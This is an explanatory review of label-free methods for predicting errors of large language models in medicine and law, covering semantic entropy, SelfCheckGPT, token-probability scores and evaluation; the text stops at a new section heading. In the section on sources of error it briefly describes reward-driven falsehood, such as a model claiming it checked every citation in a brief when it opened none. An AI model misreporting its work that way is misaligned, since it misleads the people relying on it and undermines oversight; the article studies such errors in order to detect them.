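# Predicting the errors of large language models without labelled data, in medicine, law and other high-risk fields

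## What it means to predict errors without labels

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask these models about drugs, diagnoses, contracts and case law, and some of the answers are wrong in ways the wording does not reveal. Error prediction, also called error detection, gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong, before anyone has checked it. A hospital or law firm can then release the low-scoring answers and send the rest to a person for review. Much of the literature calls this task hallucination detection, where a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, prefer "error detection" because "hallucination" means different things in different fields.

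The obvious way to build an error detector is to collect thousands of answers, have experts label each one right or wrong, and train a classifier on the labels. In medicine and law, labels are expensive and sometimes impossible to get, so researchers look for signs of error that don't require them. These signs include disagreement between repeated answers, low probabilities, patterns in the model's internal states, and the probabilities that a second model assigns to the first model's words.

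### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

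Because each step is a random draw, the same question can lead to different answers on different runs.

A setting called temperature (T) controls how randomly the model picks the next token. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 0.1 they become 0.98 and 0.02. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

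Experiments on error detection often use two temperatures. Researchers generate the answer to be judged at a low temperature and sample several more at a higher temperature as evidence about whether it is correct. Tan and colleagues use temperatures of 0 and 0.5. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1 and 1. Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over distinct meanings.

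### Four sources of error

Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to call every wrong answer a hallucination, since wrong answers that look alike can have different causes. They distinguish one of these causes from three others.

Researchers in OATML, an Oxford research group, study arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. A confabulation is a wrong answer that also depends on details that should not matter, such as the random seed used to sample it. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The group's blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turns this definition into a test by asking the same question again with a different seed and checking whether the answer changes.

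Bad training data produces a different kind of error. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, gives the example of a question about the richest person who did not finish high school. "Bill Gates" is a tempting answer because so many texts call him a dropout, but he finished high school and dropped out of university. A model trained on those texts may well give the same wrong answer on every run.

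Reasoning can also fail when the facts are right. If a patient who weighs 60 kg is prescribed 5 mg per kilogram per day in three doses, the daily total is 300 mg and each dose is 100 mg. A model that habitually skips the division by three will recommend 300 mg three times a day.

The remaining source of error is deliberate falsehood, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. This matters whether or not the model has motives, because training can reward outputs that merely look good. For example, a model rewarded for finishing tasks might report that it checked every citation in a brief when it opened none of them.

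A detector that compares repeated answers can detect only whether the answer changes. Tan and colleagues therefore define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning in every sample. They draw fifteen samples in addition to the greedy answer, and count two answers as the same if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. If even one of the fifteen differs, the error is classed as "inconsistent". The classification depends partly on chance, because a wrong answer that the model gives 90% of the time would still appear in all fifteen samples about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

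The behavioural category and the four mechanisms do not correspond one to one. Misconceptions, faulty habits of reasoning and rewarded falsehoods would all tend to repeat, but a slip in reasoning can also vary from run to run. Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes self-consistent errors, but suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later supervised training as possible causes. Whether an error repeats matters a great deal to users, because detectors that rely on disagreement between a model's answers miss the errors it repeats.

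### What a detector can read

Detectors also differ in how much of the model they need to see. Li and colleagues sort them into three levels of access. A black-box detector sees only text: the answer, further answers to the same question, or the model's own statement of its confidence. A grey-box detector also reads the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. A white-box detector reads the model's internals, chiefly its hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer on the way to the next token. (Some authors draw only one line. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks shape detection results, count token probabilities as white-box.)

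The level of access depends on who runs the model. A hospital that hosts an open model on its own machines can inspect everything the model computes, whereas a law firm that buys answers through a web service may get only text. Vendors also change what they provide. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so the researchers devised a version of semantic entropy that only counts how many sampled answers share each meaning. OpenAI had made the probabilities available by the time the paper was published.

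When a model is closed, researchers can feed its answer to a second, open model and read the second model's internals. Belikova and Rykov point out that this replaces the original model's signal with the second model's, and want researchers to say so when they report their results.

### Grading a detector

Suppose a detector has scored five answers, and an expert has then checked all five.

| Answer | Error score | Expert's verdict |
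|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.6 | right |
| C | 0.4 | right |
| D | 0.2 | wrong |
| E | 0.1 | right |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. If answers A and D are wrong and B, C and E are right, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A outscores B, C and E, while D outscores only E, so the wrong answer has the higher score in four of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

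AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A score of 0.2 therefore need not mean a 20% chance of error, and a good AUROC is not enough to decide which answers to release.

Rejection accuracy reflects that decision more closely. It is the share of right answers among those the system releases after withholding the riskiest. With all five answers released, accuracy is 60%. Withholding A raises it to 75%. Withholding B as well lowers it to 67%, and withholding C too lowers it to 50%, because B and C are right, while D, which is wrong but has a low score, is still released. Accuracy reaches 100% only when D is also withheld, which leaves a single answer. The residual error rate is the share of released answers that are wrong, or one minus rejection accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues also average rejection accuracy over all cut-offs and call the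 result AURAC. It depends more than AUROC does on the model's original accuracy, which makes it less suitable for comparing detectors across models.

Neither measure exists without the table's third column, and somebody had to fill that in.

### Where labels come back in

"Unsupervised" and "label-free" usually mean that researchers built a detector without labels. Farquhar and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it needs no labelled examples of confabulations. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, score an answer by the probabilities that a second model gives to its tokens, and train neither model for the purpose. But most label-free methods avoid labels only in training the detector, and still use them to set its threshold and test it.

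Even in training, the line between labelled and unlabelled methods is unclear. The detector in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) learns mainly from unlabelled answers, guided by a small labelled set of, for example, 32 answers. Prompting a model to judge whether an answer is true requires no training, but Farquhar and colleagues class one version as supervised because its prompt contains up to 20 worked examples that include verdicts.

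According to its implementation notes, the benchmark *OpenHalDet* uses labels in three methods known as unsupervised. CCS searches the hidden states for a direction along which a statement and its opposite receive opposite values. The direction would fit equally well if true and false were swapped, so Li and colleagues use labels to decide which end means "true". They also use labels to choose the settings for HaloScope. Their overview lists MIND as "unsupervised", but they fit its classifier on labelled answers because its original way of making training data did not carry over to their tasks. MIND's results in the benchmark are therefore not evidence about label-free detection.

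The threshold is the score above which the system withholds an answer. Belikova and Rykov write that uncertainty scores typically need calibration to set it, whereas Gorbett and Jana hold that their score can improve accuracy by abstention without labelled data or calibration. Both can be right. Withholding the riskiest tenth of answers needs no labels, and the rest will be more accurate if the ranking is better than chance. But the ranking alone is not enough to estimate how many of the released answers are still wrong.

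Testing needs labels in every case. Tan and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, use a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer, which saves labour, but someone must still have written the reference. Test scores also depend on which errors are used. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that scored 99.6% on errors a model had written on request, but the same approach scored between 66% and 69% on naturally occurring errors. These are F1 scores, which combine missed errors and false alarms.

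*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in a formal model of the task, that a detector trained only on correct statements typically cannot detect hallucinations, but that detection becomes feasible when the training data also includes statements labelled as false. This is a reason to doubt claims of reliable detection from unlabelled text. It does not rule out a score that ranks answers better than chance, which is all that most label-free methods offer.

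### Why expert labels are scarce

Labelling answers in medicine and law takes expert time. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to evaluate language models as judges, puts the cost of labelling by an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. Checking a thousand answers at that rate would cost about $83,000, even if each took only ten minutes. In law, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience graded work on 30 tasks for *JudgmentBench* (2026). For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, each item took three hours on average. A single label can also require research. In *Place Matters* (2025), two qualified lawyers looked up each law a model had cited and, if it existed, compared its text with the model's summary.

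Confidentiality further limits the supply of labelled data, since hospitals and law firms cannot simply give patient records or client files to outside graders. A labelled set also reflects the drugs and statutes current when experts made it, and a supervised detector relies on future errors resembling past ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one set of questions performed worse on another.

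Experts sometimes disagree about the correct answer, and a detector's AUROC then depends partly on whose opinion was used as the label. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's response met a given criterion. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline responses rather than clearly good or bad ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Better-written test cases might therefore remove some of the disagreement, but probably not much, because this effect explains only about 3% of the variance. In law, three experts read each excerpt in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of judgements about compliance with the EU's AI Act, and reached only moderate agreement. *PLawBench*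 states that legal reasoning often has no single correct answer.

Automatic substitutes for experts have a mixed record. *Walking a Tightrope* (Hung, Ben Rim et al., 2023) applied existing factuality metrics to medical and legal answers, and the response "Yes, No, Maybe" scored highly because part of it was correct.

### What "scalable" asks for

A scalable method must cost little per answer and must not need an expert for each one. The methods differ sharply in cost. OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer, because the model must answer several times and the answers must then be compared. Gorbett and Jana need one pass of a second model over the finished text, and estimate that methods that generate more text take 10 to 100 times as much computation as that. Either approach costs little compared with an expert at $500 an hour, although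 the difference would matter for a service that handles millions of questions.

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems whose outputs people cannot easily check, including systems more capable than their supervisors. Error scores help by directing limited human attention to the answers that most need it. Farquhar and colleagues claim progress on only part of the problem, confabulations that a person might otherwise find plausible, and say that their method does not help when outputs are systematically bad. Error detectors are also harder to test in this setting, because computing an AUROC requires known answers. Researchers therefore test them on questions that people can settle, and anyone who uses the scores on questions that people cannot settle has to assume that the scores still rank answers well.

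## Sampling several answers and measuring whether they agree

A confabulation tends to change when someone asks the same question again, so the most direct way to find one is to ask several times and compare the answers. But answers can differ in wording and still agree. For example, "KRAS G12C", "It targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS" all give the same answer. Entropy, the standard measure of how widely a distribution is spread, would still be high if calculated over these texts. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning and then measuring the spread over the groups.

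### From ten answers to one score

Farquhar and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times and graded a separate low-temperature answer as right or wrong.

A program then sorts the ten answers into groups. It compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it and that first member entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. The program has to include the question with each answer, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that the capital of France is Paris. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment, as well as general-purpose models. They chose GPT-3.5 for single-sentence answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

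The next step is to estimate how probable each group is. The likelihood-weighted version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in a group, and divides by the total for all ten answers:

p(group) = Σ P(answer), over the group ÷ Σ P(answer), over all ten answers

Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, a long answer would count for almost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them, a correction that they say has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. The count-based version, which they call discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text:

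p(group) = number of answers in the group ÷ 10

In both versions, semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(group) log p(group)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model answers "What is the target of sotorasib?" ten times. The correct answer is KRAS G12C. The count-based scores would be as follows.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 KRAS G12C | 0 |
| 10 KRAS G12D | 0 |
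| 7 KRAS G12C, 3 KRAS G12D | 0.61 |
| 4 KRAS G12C, 3 KRAS G12D, 3 EGFR | 1.09 |
| 10 different targets | 2.30 |

Weighting the answers by likelihood can change the score. If each of the seven G12C answers has a length-corrected probability of 0.8 and each of the three G12D answers has 0.5, the groups' shares become 0.79 and 0.21, and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.52.

Ten identical answers score zero whether they are right or wrong, so the method misses errors that the model repeats. The score also applies to the question rather than to any one answer. If the answers split 7/3 between G12C and G12D, the entropy is 0.61 whichever one the system returns.

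### What ten samples leave out

Zero entropy across the sampled answers does not show that the model always gives the same answer. If a different answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, the probability that it appears in none of ten samples is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty samples, the probability is about 36%.

The count-based score is too low on average when the sample is small, because a small sample can leave out meanings that the model sometimes produces. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found this by comparing count-based scores from small samples with the likelihood-weighted score from 100 samples. They treat the missing meanings like the "unseen species" problem in ecology, which is to estimate how many species a sample has missed. The Good–Turing method estimates this from the species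 that appeared exactly once. If n answers fall into k groups by meaning, and f of those groups contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is kn/(n − f). Ten answers split 6/2/1/1 give 4 × 10/8 = 5, so the sample probably missed one meaning.

McCabe and colleagues correct the entropy by combining this estimate with one based on graded entailment scores. The correction brought the ten-sample score closer to the 100-sample score for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.68 to 0.80. The estimated number of meanings also predicted errors well by itself. But when all ten answers agree, the Good–Turing estimate is one meaning, so it can't be used to detect a competing answer that the sample missed, in the case where missing one matters most.

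### How well disagreement predicts errors

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). A year later, Farquhar and colleagues tested a revised version on 30 combinations of five question sets and six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The sets included questions on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and primary-school arithmetic, and questions from Google searches. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for naive entropy, which ignores meaning. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability that it labels the main one true, scored 0.698. A supervised classifier trained on the model's hidden states and labelled answers scored 0.687. The count-based version of semantic entropy did about as well as the likelihood-weighted one, and it can be used when a vendor provides only text.

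An AUROC of 0.79 is good enough to decide which answers a reviewer should read first, but not to certify the rest.

These figures count every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, so they understate how well it finds confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be one of the main kinds of error, because the supervised classifier could in principle detect other kinds and still did worse than semantic entropy. That inference is fairly weak, since the classifier was simple, was trained on 400 questions per dataset, and may just have been poor. The researchers also withheld the source passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them. Hospitals and law firms often do give the model documents, and the mix of errors may be different there.

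The models in that study date from 2023. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models, sampling five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. The tasks have short final answers, such as a number or a letter, so a program can group the answers by exact matching. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 0.51 to 0.77, because the model made so few errors.

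Arana and colleagues conclude that grouping by meaning adds nothing on structured tasks. However, their version of semantic entropy also used exact matching, so the two methods they compared were nearly the same. Their best result, an AUROC of 0.96, came from prompts such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array". For these prompts, the program recorded only whether each answer met the constraint, which is the same as recording whether it was right. The AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on arithmetic, where the program did not have the right answer.

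### When the grouping is wrong

The result depends on which sampled answers count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case that their own system got wrong. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. An even split between them would have an entropy of 0.69 nats, higher than that of the 7/3 split between a right and a wrong drug target.

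The opposite mistake, grouping different answers together, hides errors. Farquhar and colleagues report in their blog post that the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. They recommend checking real examples before using the method in production. For a medical system, those examples should include pairs that differ by one word or digit, such as neighbouring mutations or doses.

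For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser rule, which counts two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would fix the BSkyB case by grouping the date with the year, but it would probably also merge "brain" with "central nervous system", because an inflammation of the brain is an inflammation of the central nervous system. Whether a difference in precision matters depends on the question, so no fixed rule about entailment can determine it.

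Some questions also have several correct answers. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that different correct answers to questions in NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, fell into separate groups and raised the entropy. A doctor who asks for a suitable antibiotic could get a false alarm in the same way, because more than one drug may be suitable.

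### Graded similarity instead of groups

Several later methods replace the yes-or-no decision with a degree of similarity. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes three of them. Kernel language entropy (2024) computes an entropy from graded similarities between answers. Semantic density (2024) weights the distances between meanings by the probabilities of the answers. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy (2025) combines the similarities of all pairs of answers without grouping them.

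Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object to hard grouping for another reason. Because the program compares each answer only with the first member of a group, the result can depend on the order in which the answers arrive, and one mistaken judgement can create a group that should not exist. Their method gives every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1:

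similarity = √(closeness in meaning × entailment one way × entailment the other way)

Closeness in meaning is calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. If "1 October 1998" and "1998" have a closeness of 0.9 and entailment scores of 0.95 and 0.3, their similarity is 0.51. The original method would have treated them as different. Each answer can belong partly to several groups. Li and Du measure the spread with Rényi entropy, a generalisation of H with an extra setting that controls how much rare meanings count. A common version is −log Σp², which gives 0.54 for the 7/3 split.

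It is unclear whether the more complex methods detect more errors. In the comparison by McCabe and colleagues, two simple estimates of the number of meanings ranked above all but one of the other black-box methods, which included kernel language entropy and semantic nearest neighbour entropy. Li, Dai and Li report that, on Llama 3 8B, kernel language entropy scored lower than ordinary semantic entropy on two question sets (0.760 against 0.778, and 0.670 against 0.705) and higher on NQ-Open (0.710 against 0.676). One would expect graded similarity to help on NQ-Open, because correct answers differ there. But the same paper gives both 0.715 and 0.629, in separate comparisons, for what appears to be the same semantic entropy method on the same model and questions, so gaps of three or four points are weak evidence that one method is better.

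Extra settings can also make labelled data necessary, because choosing the values that best separate right answers from wrong ones requires knowing which answers are right. Li and Du avoid this by fixing the balance between closeness and entailment in advance and using it for every dataset.

### Changing the wording of the question

All of these methods repeat the same prompt and vary only the random seed. A model might answer "What is the target of sotorasib?" identically ten times and still give a different answer to "Which mutant protein does sotorasib inhibit?" Prompt-variation methods test for this instability by collecting answers to several versions of the question and treating disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. Vipulanandan and colleagues name two examples, SPUQ (2024) and semantically invariant perturbation sampling (2025), and note that both need repeated queries.

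Rewording a question may expose some errors that repeating it does not, because it tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method and compare it to cross-examination. The main risk is that the new wording changes the question. "What is the first-line treatment?" and "What is the most effective treatment?" can have different correct answers, and a system that treats them as equivalent will report a false disagreement. The test will also miss an error if the model gives the same wrong answer under every wording.

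### Checking long answers piece by piece

A discharge summary or a legal memo contains many statements, so two complete versions will almost never entail each other. A detector for long text therefore has to break the text up.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, break it into sentences. The model writes a passage at a temperature of 0 and then 20 more passages at a temperature of 1, and a program checks how well the 20 samples support each sentence of the original. Manakul and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They compared five ways of measuring support:

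| Version | Score for each sentence | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | How far it is, on average, from the most similar sentence in each sample | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Question answering | How often multiple-choice questions about it get a different answer from the samples | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Word count | How rare its rarest word is in the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 |
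| Entailment model | Average probability that a sample contradicts it | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Prompt | Share of samples that a language model judges not to support it | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (average) | No samples needed | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Guessing | | 73.0 | 27.0 |

The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure what share of the flagged sentences belong to the target class as the detector flags more of them. Random guessing scores 73 on false sentences because 73% of the sentences were false, so the scores above 90 are less impressive than they look. The column for true sentences shows more clearly how far the methods differ.

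SelfCheckGPT scores the particular statement, unlike semantic entropy. If sotorasib's target is KRAS G12C in seven of ten samples and G12D in the other three, the prompt version gives the G12C sentence a score of 0.3 and the G12D sentence 0.7.

When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the prompt version's correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Agreement between samples is a usable substitute when no such evidence is available.

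Checking whole sentences is still coarse, because one sentence can contain a true date and a false place. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) divides the text into facts written as triples, such as (sotorasib, targets, KRAS G12C), and checks these for consistency.

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long text in a similar spirit. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little coverage elsewhere. A model split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and the researchers found that 45 were false. Regenerating each sentence would not have worked, because the model might write about the person's family in one version and their career in the next, which is a difference in topic and not a disagreement. The researchers turned each claim back into questions instead:

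1. A model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
2. GPT-4 answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
3. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
4. The average over the six questions is the claim's error score.

If more than half of the answers to a question contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the program gives that question the maximum entropy. When a biography has confidently stated a birthplace, later answers that the birthplace is unknown are a reasonable warning sign.

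The method had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but P(True) gave slightly better accuracy once the system withheld the riskiest 20% of claims. Most of the procedure's errors came from poorly targeted questions. The test is small, with 45 false claims across 21 biographies, and claims about the same person are unlikely to be independent. Methods of this kind cannot find omissions, such as an allergy that the summary should have mentioned, because they only check claims that the text makes.

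Consistency checks are harder to apply to long chains of reasoning, because two correct solutions may take different routes and a wrong one may match a correct one until the last line. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) applied such checks to GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from a mathematics competition. The checks detected wrong solutions well but struggled to recognise correct ones. A detector that cannot recognise correct solutions would send nearly all of them to the reviewer. Since 86% of the solutions contained an error, a program that flagged every solution would also have detected the wrong ones.

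### The cost of asking repeatedly

Comparing the answers accounts for part of the roughly tenfold increase in computation that semantic entropy requires. If all ten answers agree, the program makes nine comparisons, and if they all differ it makes 45. Each comparison runs in both directions. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that about five samples are plenty in practice. Manakul and colleagues also found that most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. Using four samples instead of 20 reduced the correlation between scores from the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT and human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76.

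Checking long text takes much more computation. The biographies contain about seven claims each, and each claim needs 18 new answers, so checking one biography takes nearly 130 short answers as well as the questions and comparisons. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT needs 20 judgements per sentence, or about 160 for a typical eight-sentence passage. Manakul and colleagues recommend the entailment version as the practical compromise because it performs almost as well with a much smaller model. Semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling by estimating the entropy from the hidden states of a single pass.

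### How further training narrows the answers

Sampling methods work only if a model's answers vary when it is likely to be wrong, which depends on how developers trained it. Developers first produce a base model by pretraining on large amounts of text. They then usually train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and on pairs of better and worse answers (often by direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Many also use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well on some test.

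These methods are well suited to base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) took 50 samples per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of samples in the largest group with how often that group was right. For base models that answered directly, the two nearly always matched. Among questions on which 70% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time.

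Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. Suppose a model gives its most likely answers a probability of 70%, but only 60% of them are right. It could predict its training text better by moving some probability away from those answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would improve its predictions. They also assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn.

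DPO and RL optimise something else, so the argument no longer applies. In the experiments, models with this further training were often overconfident, meaning that their samples agreed more than their accuracy justified. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the SFT version stayed fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version did not. Step-by-step reasoning also made calibration worse, sometimes because samples agreed less than accuracy justified. When base models reasoned before answering school arithmetic questions, the majority answer was almost always right even though many samples disagreed with it, so treating high entropy as a sign of error would produce false alarms.

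When all the samples have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With ten samples for each of 200 questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten answers with the same meaning on 1.0% of questions, and the fully trained version did so on 28.5%. Among these questions, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The share was much lower for the other trained models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3.

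Liu's exact percentages deserve caution because they depend on how answers are grouped. On the full set of 790 questions, the share for Qwen3-14B was 40% when Liu grouped answers by overlapping pairs of letters, but 79% with embeddings. The effect of answer length is also unclear. In one experiment on 50 questions, the share fell from 32% to 8% when the token limit rose from 40 to 200, but in another on 200 questions it was still 33.5% at 200 tokens. The contrast between the base and trained versions of Qwen is more convincing because Liu measured both in the same way.

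Liu attributes the loss of diversity to DPO, not SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage at which diversity falls depends on the training data. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from every stage of training, and measured how far apart 16 answers to the same prompt were in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

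| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | | | | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity in SFT, where it was trained on the reasoning of only two other models. Instruct was trained on a broader mix of sources and lost more in DPO. Switching off Think's reasoning when it answered did not restore the diversity. The answers often became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning, which is another reason not to measure disagreement by wording alone.

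Some loss of diversity is welcome, because a model that has learned the right answer should stop giving wrong ones. But error detection suffers if answers also converge on questions the model still gets wrong, where disagreement is most needed to detect errors. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the number of different answers fell on average across all questions during RL training, and was even lower on questions the model had not yet solved.

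Raising the temperature only partly solves the problem. In Liu's test on 50 questions, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still did for 38% at 1.5. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) links this limited effect to further training, which concentrates probability on a few continuations, and finds that the concentration increases as the answer gets longer.

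Li, Dai and Li found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one question set were identical in all ten samples, and tried to restore the variation by training. They trained models on several wordings of each correct answer, expecting that a model trained to vary its wording would also vary its meaning when it lacked the knowledge to answer. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.732 to as much as 0.839. But ordinary SFT on the same task raised it to 0.803, and accuracy fell from 59% to 53% in the version with the best AUROC. For Llama 3 8B, a DPO version raised the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816 with no loss of accuracy. The training data is built from reference answers, so the resulting detector is no longer label-free.

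A hospital or law firm can find out how serious the problem is for its own model without labels by sampling ten answers to each of a few hundred typical questions and counting how often all ten mean the same thing. Semantic entropy cannot rank the answers to the questions where all ten agree, and someone would have to check a sample of those answers to learn how many are wrong.

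## Signals from a single answer, and how the detectors compare

Several methods take less compute than repeated sampling because they need only the answer the user will see. They use the probabilities of its tokens, the model's own rating of it, or signs of uncertainty in the model's hidden states.

### Token probabilities

Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words, on average. For an answer of n tokens,

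perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens))

Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a perplexity of 1.11. If the third has a probability of 0.3 instead, the perplexity is 1.60. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so calculating perplexity takes almost no extra compute, and it requires no labels.

Token entropy takes the alternatives into account as well. At each step it is

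h = −Σ p log p, over every token in the vocabulary

Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 if a single alternative has the other half, and 2.65 if fifty alternatives have 1% each. Perplexity is the same in both cases.

Neither measure distinguishes uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about how to word it. Averaging also hides a single low-probability token in a long answer. Suppose that in a sentence of 40 tokens, 39 have a probability of 0.95 and the one that names the mutation has a probability of 0.3. The perplexity is 1.08, only slightly above the 1.05 it would be if all 40 tokens had a probability of 0.95.

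The calibrated entropy score tries to fix this by also using the highest entropy in the answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, define it as

score = √(F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy))

where F(x) is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers with an entropy of x or less. If F is 0.70 for the answer's mean entropy and 0.98 for its highest, the score is 0.83. Ideally the reference set would contain only correct answers, which requires labels. The label-free version uses all the answers, on the assumption that few are wrong. If wrong answers supply 10% of the tokens, F moves by at most 0.1 at any point.

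Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models and eight question sets, with 500 answers for each combination. The labelled and label-free versions had almost identical AUROCs, and the score's average rank was close to that of the best methods that need several samples. But for both models whose results they tabulate, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC was within about 0.02 of perplexity's on every question set. They also tested the score on the same answers that made up the reference set. The case for preferring it to perplexity is therefore weak, and weaker still for answers of fewer than ten tokens, which contain too few entropies to compare.

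### Asking the model to rate its answer

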